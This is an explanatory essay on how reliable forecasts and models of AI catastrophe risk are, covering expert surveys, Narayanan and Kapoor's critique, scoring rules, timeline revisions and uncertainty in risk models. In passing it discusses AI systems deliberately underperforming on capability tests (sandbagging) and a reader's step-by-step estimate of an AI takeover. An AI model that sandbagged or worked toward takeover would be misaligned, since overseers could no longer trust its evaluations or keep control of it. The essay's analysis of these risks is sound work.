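Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. Surveys of people who work on AI safety often give medians of around 25% for extinction or a similar disaster by 2100, but people who think the risk is negligible seldom choose that work. Saeri and colleagues sent 826 traceable invitations for the MIT survey, and 20% of those invited completed it. Other respondents nominated themselves, and everyone rated only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues accept that this may have favoured people who were already worried. The 2022 AI experts gave more than twice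 LEAP's figure for a catastrophe by 2100, although AI has advanced a great deal since. LEAP recruited a different and broader group, so its lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried.

In the 2023 study, large differences remained even when everyone answered the same question and had heard the same arguments. These differences reflect disagreements about how fast AI will improve and how well people will control it, and these two disagreements multiply together. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance that AI will surpass humans by some date and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it does, while another gives 90% and 25%. Their overall estimates are 0.4% and 22.5%. A 4.5-fold disagreement about technology and a 12.5-fold disagreement about safety produce a 56-fold gap. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave only about a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2050,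 which helps explain the group's low estimates.

People who give the same number can also hold different views. Lohn points out that a 25% estimate might come from someone who thinks the evidence is nearly complete and mostly points away from a catastrophe, or from someone who has almost no evidence, three-quarters of which points away from one. New research could easily change the second person's estimate but would hardly affect the first's. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts, so a range of the experts' best guesses leaves out much of their uncertainty.

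Evidence can settle the disagreement about how fast AI will progress sooner than it can settle the rest. LEAP's unconditional estimate of 0.3% for 2030 depends on how likely the experts thought rapid progress was in mid-2026, and forecasters have recently tended to underestimate progress. For an official who now considers rapid progress likely, the experts' 1% for that scenario is a better starting point.

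## Can forecasts of an unprecedented event justify policy?

Forecasters who have heard each other's arguments can still differ more than a hundredfold on the chance of an AI catastrophe. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. They object to governments using forecasts to justify rules, but not to forecasting as research, and they accept that it may help companies.

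Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle of liberal democracy that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, but a government that stops developers from releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and run, harms everyone who would have benefited and has to tell them why. Citing a 10% forecast of extinction is a poor justification unless the forecasters can defend the number. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible defences: the frequency of comparable past events, a theory from which to deduce the probability, and the forecaster's record of accuracy. They think all three fail for extinction by AI.

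### Are there comparable events?

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of a reference class, meaning a group of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes judgement, since "similar" could mean living in the same city or driving the same car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder for political events. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified superforecasters, pointed out that a Greek exit could still be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

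People have proposed comparing extinction by AI with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

The usual objection is that comparability is a matter of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, so they can only claim that the available reference classes are too remote. Unique events can still be forecast. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* recounts that the research agency of the US intelligence community funded four large forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015 to learn how to predict such events better. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that superforecasters' methods work in geopolitics. For AI, one reader of their essay proposed using meetings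 between societies with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, as a reference class.

Suppose forecasters compare AI with ten earlier technologies that transformed the economy, none of which killed most of humanity. Ten cases without a disaster are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a disaster rate as high as 26%. Past encounters between unequal societies would suggest a much higher rate. To choose between these comparisons, a forecaster has to decide whether advanced AI will be more like a tool or more like a rival, which is most of what people disagree about. The past therefore offers some guidance, but not enough to support a figure such as 3%.

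### Can a theory supply the probability?

Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids even though no large one has struck in recorded history. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. They use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

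AI has no equivalent of the asteroid models. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much weaker than the asteroid ones, and note that they don't address loss of control. They add that no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong. For a poorly understood technology, the possibility that the model is wrong may matter more than anything in it.

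Defenders of forecasting answer that stating probabilities is useful even without a theory, because it exposes where people disagree. The discussion under the essay contains a good example. One reader split an AI takeover into five steps, each conditional on the ones before:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI reaches human-level ability this century | 95% |
| Developers build powerful agents before making them safe becomes easy | 65% |
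| Attempts to make those agents safe fail | 20% |
| The unsafe agents are able to take over | 50% |
| No safe AI stops them | 15% |
| **All five** | **about 0.9%** |

A critic who accepts the other three figures but puts the third step at 60% and the last at 50% gets 9%, so the disagreement is about those two steps. Another reader argued that a single chain of steps makes the total too low, because many companies will build such systems and takeover could happen in many ways.

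But the first reader's own estimate was about one in 10,000. They had reduced the 0.9% roughly a hundredfold because the story resembled the beliefs of doomsday cults and because detailed predictions about the distant future usually fail. These may be good reasons, but nobody can check whether they justify dividing by a hundred rather than by ten.

Verbal estimates can be too vague to guide policy, since "extremely unlikely" could mean anything from 2% to 0.0001%. In 1961 the US general David Gray judged that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success, by which he meant odds of about three to one against. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* suggests that a number might have prevented the blunder. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they want forecasters to publish their reasoning and praise the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament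 for doing so. But they think officials should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' numbers and report an average.

### Can a track record show whom to trust?

A forecaster who cannot fully explain an estimate might still earn trust through a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this for two reasons. First, skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to another. They point out that nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land. Second, forecasts of rare events have very little effect on a forecaster's score, so a good score is weak evidence of skill at forecasting such events.

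They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports that probability. G does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster by design, and the question is how many forecasts it would take for their scores to show it.

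Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, if it rains and ln 0.2, or −1.61, if it stays dry. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one event in a hundred. G's caution lowers its score on those events by about 0.0025 points on average, or about 0.000025 points per forecast overall. Luck typically moves the score on a single forecast by about 0.5 points, which is 20,000 times as much.

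Averaging over more forecasts reduces the effect of luck, but only in proportion to the square root of their number. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before F had a 95% chance of the better average score. Under the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion. These figures are rough, and including the constants that the authors drop raises the first figure to about two billion.

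The result depends heavily on F and G forecasting different events, because most of the luck then comes from who gets the more predictable questions. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and about 100,000 questions would be enough, including about 1,000 on rare events. Large overestimates are even easier to catch. If 300 unrelated events each had the 1% chance a forecaster gave them, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened.

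Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they say that a habit of overestimating rare risks cannot be detected empirically. A weaker version of their conclusion still holds, because the same check on forecasts of one in 10,000 needs 30,000 events, and the 2022 tournament had 172 questions. Even a perfect record on rare earthquakes and bankruptcies would not show whether the skill extends to AI.

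### Why does scoring punish low forecasts more?

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who says 1% when the true chance of an event is one in a million loses an average of 0.01 points compared with a correct forecast. A forecaster who says one in a million when the true chance is 1% loses an average of 0.08 points, about eight times as much. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 1% loses only 0.01 points. If it does happen, a forecast of 1% scores −4.6, a forecast of one in a million scores −13.8, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity, which no later scores can offset.

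The Brier score penalizes the two errors equally, because the average penalty for an error depends only on the distance between the forecast and the true probability. That penalty is only about 0.0001 points here, so neither error changes the score much.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the logarithmic scoring rule gives an unsure forecaster a reason to choose the higher end of their range. In a footnote, they say more exactly that the rule rewards reporting the average of the range. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or 1%, that average is 0.34%, which is 34 times the middle value. Whether this counts as inflation depends on how an official uses the figure. It is the right one for multiplying probability by damage, but it will mislead an official who takes it for the forecaster's most likely value.

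Nobody can score forecasts of extinction against outcomes, so the 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. This method has worked elsewhere, for instance in forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's published medians give future participants an obvious number to stay close to. Later forecasts could then agree more closely without any new evidence.

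Narayanan and Kapoor think the selection problem in surveys of AI safety researchers affects forecasters too, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction is common. They add that in some circles a high estimate of doom signals commitment to the cause. These suspicions are reasonable, but they do not show how large the bias is. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find those less persuasive and leave them out because the people who want restrictions cite high estimates.

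### How have AI forecasts turned out?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. Participants had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. Across that question and three others about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

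The same people had been too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 were 30 to 60 times too high. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the current trend.

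The most important result for regulators is that accuracy on the short-term questions does not help them decide whose estimate of catastrophe to believe. People who did well on those questions were as worried about the long-term risks as people who did badly. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who insisted on using the estimates to prefer the superforecasters'. These results do not support that advice, and the superforecasters did worse on AI. But there were only 38 questions, and many of them were not about AI.

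More recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious as well. Todd notes that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of the prize problems. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

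Even specialists who revise their forecasts every few months have been surprised. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead brought forward their forecasts for the automation of programming by more than a year (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, they hardly changed their forecasts and wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

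Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even the team member with the earliest forecast had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Nextgov/FCW.

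The new dates depend on uncertain evidence too. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, which would put AI's contribution between about 1.2-fold and 2.5-fold. A forecast date can move by a year or more in a single season, so a regulator would be unwise to prepare only for the median date.

### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating harm?

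All these misses concern what AI can do. To forecast a catastrophe, a forecaster also has to judge what people will do with the AI, whether it will act against them and how well they will defend themselves. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. That forecast combines a view of AI progress, which people can test against the record, with a view about control of AI that has not yet been tested.

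The little evidence on the second step suggests that forecasters err in the opposite direction. Those who predicted the results of the laboratory trial with novices expected AI to help much more than it did. So it would be a mistake to multiply forecasters' estimates of catastrophe by the factor by which they underestimated progress in mathematics. An official can correct for their habit of expecting new capabilities too late, but has no comparable record for correcting their estimates of harm.

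Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar distinction in 2024. They supported forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because these events happen often enough to show who predicts them well. They warned that a forecast's value to policymakers depends on how the event is defined. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure. But the question required only that AI match people on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought meant little for policy.

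### Who has to justify what?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. But they reject restrictions on AI development because they consider them unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction.

Several readers objected that uncertainty cuts both ways, and here I think it is hard to see an adequate answer.

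If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, nobody can know that restrictions would raise it, because claims about the effects of restrictions are also forecasts about an unprecedented event. The same objection applies to supporters of restrictions, since the losses from slowing AI down are also unknown and could be enormous.

Narayanan and Kapoor defend their position by arguing that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom. This political principle is respectable, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of forecasts, and governments don't apply it everywhere. The builder of a reactor or an airliner, for example, has to show that it is safe before it can be used. People who would bear the risk from AI could also reasonably reject the government's reasons for leaving them exposed to it.

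Another reply is that refusing to give a number leaves an implicit one in place. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion in damage. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 0.02%:

$1 billion ÷ (½ × $10 trillion) = 0.0002

An official who rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that, whether or not they say so. This reply succeeds, and it also shows that the decision may not need much precision. If credible estimates run from 0.05% to 5%, the rule is worth its cost at every estimate in that range, and nobody has to settle the hundredfold disagreement. If they run from 0.001% to 1%, the official can't decide from the estimates alone and needs some other way to choose.

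Readers also pointed out in the discussion that a forecast of catastrophe already includes whatever the forecaster expects people to do about it. If astronomers were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop deflecting asteroids. Similarly, a forecaster may give a low probability of an AI catastrophe because they expect governments to regulate. An official who cites that figure as a reason not to regulate is rejecting an assumption it depends on. To avoid this mistake, officials need one forecast that assumes the rule is adopted and another that assumes it is not.

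Officials can justify some measures with almost no forecasting. At an event described in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, disaster-management expert Juliette Kayyem said officials should judge success by harm avoided, such as holding deaths to 4,000 instead of 100,000. A hospital's plan for working without computers would save lives after a cyberattack, a storm or a software fault, so its value does not depend much on how likely any one of them is.

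A government must still justify its policy, but it can do so without defending an exact probability. It can publish test results and incident reports, explain the steps by which harm might occur, and show that a rule is worth its cost across a stated range of probabilities. That may be enough for cheap, reversible measures, such as a duty to report incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that forecasts need less justification when the stakes of a policy are lower. A ban on developing more capable models would need much stronger reasons than a survey median can provide.

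### The critics' position in late 2026

Critics of catastrophe forecasts can still consider AI important. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They used the word to reject the idea of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they expect how quickly people and organisations change to limit AI's effects on society more than the technology itself does. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. They disagree both with people who think superintelligence will remove such obstacles and with people who want to keep institutions as they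 are.

They want many kinds of defence against AI risks, including but not limited to making AI systems pursue the intended goals, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that governments can rely on keeping such models from people who would misuse them. These positions don't depend on an agreed probability of catastrophe, so they are easier to defend than the 2024 claim that restrictions would increase the risk. They do grant that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

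Kapoor and colleagues have not ruled out that AI could automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, so repeating such tests should show within about a year which side is closer to right about AI's abilities, though they will provide much less evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

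## How does a risk figure come to look more exact than it is?

Narayanan and Kapoor complained that forecasters cannot defend their numbers. A risk model is easier to defend because its steps are visible, but the arithmetic can make the result look more exact than any of the inputs. In the earlier ransomware example, the experts guessed that 260 criminal groups each make six attempts a year, that 3% of attempts succeed, and that each success causes $1.1 million in damage. Multiplying these guesses gives $51.48 million a year, a figure with four digits even though each guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

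### Errors multiply as well

Suppose each of the four inputs could be up to three times too high or too low. If the errors are unrelated, some will partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by a factor of nine either way. (On a logarithmic scale, the combined size of unrelated errors grows with the square root of their number, so four of them give 3² = 9.) If all four are wrong in the same direction, the factor is 3⁴ = 81. For a best estimate of $50 million, the range is about $6 million to $450 million in the first case and $0.6 million to $4 billion in the second.

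| Inputs, each uncertain threefold | Errors unrelated | Errors half correlated | Errors all in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| 4 | 9-fold | 32-fold | 81-fold |
| 9 | 27-fold | about 1,600-fold | about 20,000-fold |

Errors are correlated when one mistaken belief affects several inputs. An expert who overrates AI will probably overestimate how many new criminals it attracts, how many attacks each can launch and how often those attacks succeed. The true values can also be correlated, since more criminals will attempt an attack that works more often. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber models leave out correlations between the true values. They take all the inputs for each simulated total from one expert, which helps account for correlated errors but cannot reveal a mistake that every expert shares.

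Accounting for how the inputs are related requires an estimate for each pair, and each of these estimates is itself uncertain. Five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Most current models therefore treat the inputs as independent, an assumption Jackson and colleagues consider "rarely justified".

### One hidden cause behind several steps

Assuming independence can also shift the central estimate. Suppose an attack has five steps and criminals using AI have a 30% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.24% of the time. If success at all five depends only on one hidden capability, so that an AI system good enough for the first step is good enough for the rest, the attack succeeds 30% of the time.

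The truth will usually be somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the AI has the capability, and that each step works 90% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The average for every step is still 30%, but the whole attack now succeeds about 15% of the time, or 60 times as often as it would if the steps were independent. Jackson and colleagues expect this sort of pattern, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

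The remedy is to ask experts for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. In this example, success at the first step is evidence that the AI has the capability, so the chance of completing the second rises from 30% to 70%. SaferAI's modellers ask for such estimates. But an expert working through a dozen steps may still estimate each one as if it were independent of the others, which reintroduces the error without anyone noticing.

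Wrongly assuming that safeguards fail independently makes a system look safer than it is. Three filters that each miss 10% of dangerous requests would together miss 0.1% if their failures were independent, but up to 10% if the same trick got past all three.

The same error can also affect many models. Every estimate based on a test of AI ability depends on the test having shown what the system can do. Testers may not try hard enough, or the system may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues think that properly allowing for this would outweigh every other input in their models. If there is a 20% chance that the tests missed something important, and the true risk would then be ten times the reported figure, the expected risk in every scenario is 2.8 times that figure, so adding more scenarios wouldn't average the error out.

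### What the total leaves out

A model's total includes only the scenarios that someone has built. SaferAI's team, for example, chose nine scenarios from 560 possible combinations. Within each scenario, an attack can also succeed by a route the modellers left out. Engineers often add a "leak" term for such routes, much like Kaplan and Garrick's final entry for everything nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, though they say they don't claim to have covered every path.

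In 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed AI risk models. The participants suggested that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds. A lower bound can still show which attacks matter most or which of two safeguards is better. It is much less useful for showing that a system is safe, because that requires knowing how high the risk could be.

Suppose nine modelled scenarios add up to $1 billion a year and the regulator's limit is $1.5 billion. The system passes if the nine cover four-fifths of the true risk, which would then be $1.25 billion, but not if they cover only a fifth, which would make it $5 billion. Jackson and colleagues note that there is no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where experts have catalogued attacks for decades. The scenarios may miss the most risk from attacks that only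 AI makes possible. Murray and colleagues mention AI agents that attack self-driving vehicles with AI-written worms, although they expect such new attacks to make up a small part of the risk over a 12-month period.

Calling a total a "lower bound" can also be too confident. The label is correct only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high, and SaferAI's could be, because its models assume that attackers get past every safeguard and that defenders do not improve. An official may read such a total as "at least $1 billion" when the true figure is lower.

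### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these ranges take the model for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, looked at what happens when it may be wrong. They point out that a safety report gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

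Suppose a developer calculates that the yearly chance of a disaster is one in a million. The argument looks solid, so a reviewer gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and thinks the risk would be 1% if it does. The sum is:

(0.000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011

The total risk is then 11 in a million, ten of which come from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The 1% chance of a flaw is a guess, and at 0.01% the total would be 1.1 in a million. The result depends mostly on how far the reviewer trusts the argument, so the developer's figure can't settle how large the risk is, and 11 in a million is not a better measurement of it.

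A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. For a new field like AI risk modelling, one in ten seems more realistic. The same calculation then gives a risk of about one in 1,000, and the original estimate of one in a million hardly affects the result.

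A risk estimate can be flawed because the background theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or somebody makes a mistake in the calculation. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction, involving lithium-7, out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

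One of their examples is a safety study for a particle collider in New York State. Using an argument of about 30 steps, the study put the chance of a runaway reaction that would destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the reported risk. After the collider had run for five years, researchers found a gap in the reasoning. The corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so a flawed argument does not necessarily mean a dangerous machine. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 study of how courts should treat such risks, reports that one physicist spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰, a level of confidence that no human reasoning can support.

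When a risk estimate is close to zero, allowing for a possible flaw in the calculation raises it, because the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower. If a report puts the risk at 10%, a small chance of error barely changes the estimate and could move it either way. The formula is therefore most useful for challenging claims that a risk is negligible, and it gives no reason to raise a forecaster's 5% or 10%.

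A second argument can help a lot if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first, so a regulator gains more from a second team with a different method than from another decimal place in the estimate. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed in only one case in a million, and the total risk in the example falls back to about 1.01 in a million.

### Testing a model before anything has happened

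Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against historical records the way insurers can check a flood model, and the model is meant to help prevent the events that would test it. Jackson and colleagues say the workshop did not resolve this problem, but participants suggested several partial tests.

Researchers can test individual steps in a risk model. A randomised trial can measure how much AI helps novice hackers with one stage of an attack, and modellers can compare the result with their own estimate before they put it into the model. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions for such trials in advance. One of their models also predicts a rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group, large enough for security companies to notice, once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks. If the rise doesn't come, something in the model is probably wrong, though it may be hard to say what,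 since AI and crime are both changing quickly. The baseline risk will also become harder to estimate as fewer attacks take place without AI.

A sensitivity test varies one input across its plausible range to see how much the result changes. In the ransomware example, suppose the number of groups ranges from 100 to 700 and the damage per successful attack from $0.9 million to $1.3 million. Varying the number of groups gives totals from $20 million to $139 million, while varying the damage gives totals from only $42 million to $61 million. A regulator that can fund only one study would therefore reduce the uncertainty more by getting a better count of criminal groups. The workshop also proposed checking whether the inputs keep the same ranking by importance when different experts supply the numbers. Jackson and colleagues accept that a model can pass these tests and still be inaccurate. A sensitivity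 test cannot reveal a missing scenario, because it varies only the inputs already in the model.

Many participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building with the data now available, and Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail may give "a false sense of accuracy". Arithmetic alone can produce this effect. Suppose an expert is uncertain about total damage by a factor of nine either way. A modeller splits the total into four quantities that are multiplied together, and the expert feels sure of each to within a factor of two. If the modeller treats the errors as independent, the total appears uncertain by only a factor of four, even though there is no new evidence about crime.

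Workshop participants preferred several simple models with different assumptions to one elaborate model. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, in which case an official can rely on the order more than on either estimate. However, the matching order is weak evidence if both models' inputs came from the same experts. Participants also wanted modellers to keep a list of their assumptions with the evidence for each, and to revise the model when an event, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, overturns one of them, instead of waiting for a yearly review.

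### From the model to the headline

Modellers usually state their doubts, but other people tend to leave these out when they repeat the number. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the 1975 Reactor Safety Study gave a range, though it was far too narrow. *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy* reports interviews about a British model of how many lives a minimum price for alcohol would save. One academic did not expect ministers to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35", but wanted them to acknowledge that the number came from a model.

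The economist Charles Manski has collected cases in which analysts state policy predictions with far more confidence than their evidence allows. One, described in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011), is an estimate by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) for the 2010 health care reform. In a 25-page letter, the CBO's director told Congress that the legislation would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. The New York Times repeated the figure without questioning it. For the following decade, the same letter gave only a "broad range" because the uncertainties were so great. Manski points out that uncertainty does not begin suddenly in the eleventh year. The CBO gave a single figure for the first ten years because that was its established practice.

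Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the same office, replied that the reform would raise deficits by $562 billion. The two predictions were $700 billion apart, and neither came with a range. Manski calls such pairs "dueling certitudes". They can arise without any mistake in calculation, because each side can reason correctly from its own assumptions.

Another pair of studies estimated the cost of reducing American cocaine use by 1%. Analysts at RAND, a research institute, put it at $783 million for controlling drugs in the producing countries and $34 million for treating users. The Institute for Defense Analyses responded with an estimate of a few tens of millions of dollars a year for intercepting drugs near their source. The White House's drug policy director cited the first study in Congress to argue for treatment, and the chairman of a House subcommittee cited the second to argue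 for interception. A National Research Council committee chaired by Manski examined both studies and concluded that neither was a sound basis for policy.

People with a stake in AI policy will have the same opportunity. In the earlier model with four inputs, each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, a developer who chooses the lowest defensible value for each input gets a result 81 times below the central estimate, and a campaigner who chooses the highest gets one 81 times above it. Their results differ by a factor of more than 6,500, although all their assumptions are within the range that experts accept. Ord and colleagues add that this can happen without bad faith, because people who hope for a particular answer tend to build models that produce it.

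A guess can also come to look more reliable as others review and cite it. Suppose a modeller guesses that there are 10 criminal groups. A reviewer who would have said 40 sees the 10 and suggests 20. The next study cites 20 as an expert-reviewed figure, and a third study reports that its own estimate agrees with the literature. Murray and colleagues list anchoring on an initial figure among the weaknesses of their method, since their reviewers saw a finished model before giving an opinion. They suggest having several experts build models separately first, which would cost more.

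Manski uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for assuming without good reason that what held in a study will hold elsewhere. Trials of heart drugs often measure cholesterol because heart attacks take too long to observe, and regulators then assume that a drug that improves cholesterol levels will prevent heart attacks. AI risk models use benchmark scores as a similar substitute for the harm itself. The scores are quick to measure, but nobody yet knows how closely they track the harm.

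Officials often ask for a single number. According to a story that Manski thinks may be apocryphal, President Lyndon Johnson told an economist who offered a range, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." The magazine Reason made a better argument for a single number, which is that a single figure from a neutral office stops politicians from picking whichever end of a range suits them. But the health care case shows that they can reject that figure and bring their own. British departments must give upper and lower bounds for a law's costs and benefits as well as a central estimate, so officials can have a range and still have a single number to work with.

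Manski's alternative is to show what follows from each assumption. He and the criminologist Daniel Nagin studied whether locking up young offenders in Utah made them more likely to offend again. Without any assumption about how judges chose sentences, the data supported only weak conclusions. If judges chose whatever sentence would best prevent reoffending, the data suggested that confining every offender would increase crime. If judges confined only the offenders they considered high-risk, the data suggested that confining every offender would reduce it. The study shows readers which assumption the disagreement is about, which neither cocaine study does.

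### Are words any safer?

Murray and colleagues argue for using numbers because vague words can hide disagreement and make claims impossible to test. If an official avoids numbers and says that an AI system gives attackers "significant uplift", two experts can both accept the phrase when one means 10% more successful attacks and the other means ten times as many. They will not discover that they disagree, and no later evidence can prove either of them wrong. But if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent records show no change, its builders have to explain why. Jackson and colleagues similarly say that "meaningful uplift", a phrase used in AI companies' safety frameworks, identifies a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

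Vague words can hide uncertainty just as well as exact numbers can. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski complained that experts acknowledged the pandemic's uncertainties in words but did not measure them well. A government that hears only that the outlook is "highly uncertain" does not know whether to prepare for twice as many hospital patients or twenty times as many.

Many organisations compromise by using a risk matrix, a grid that sorts likelihood and severity into a few bands and gives each cell a score. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that these grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose an assessor multiplies a likelihood score by a damage score. A likelihood of 1% to 10% scores two and anything higher scores three, while damage of $10 million to $100 million scores two. A 9% chance of losing $90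 million then scores four and an 11% chance of losing $11 million scores six, although the expected loss is $8.1 million in the first case and about $1.2 million in the second.

| Risk | Yearly chance | Damage | Score | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $90 million | 2 × 2 = 4 | $8.1 million |
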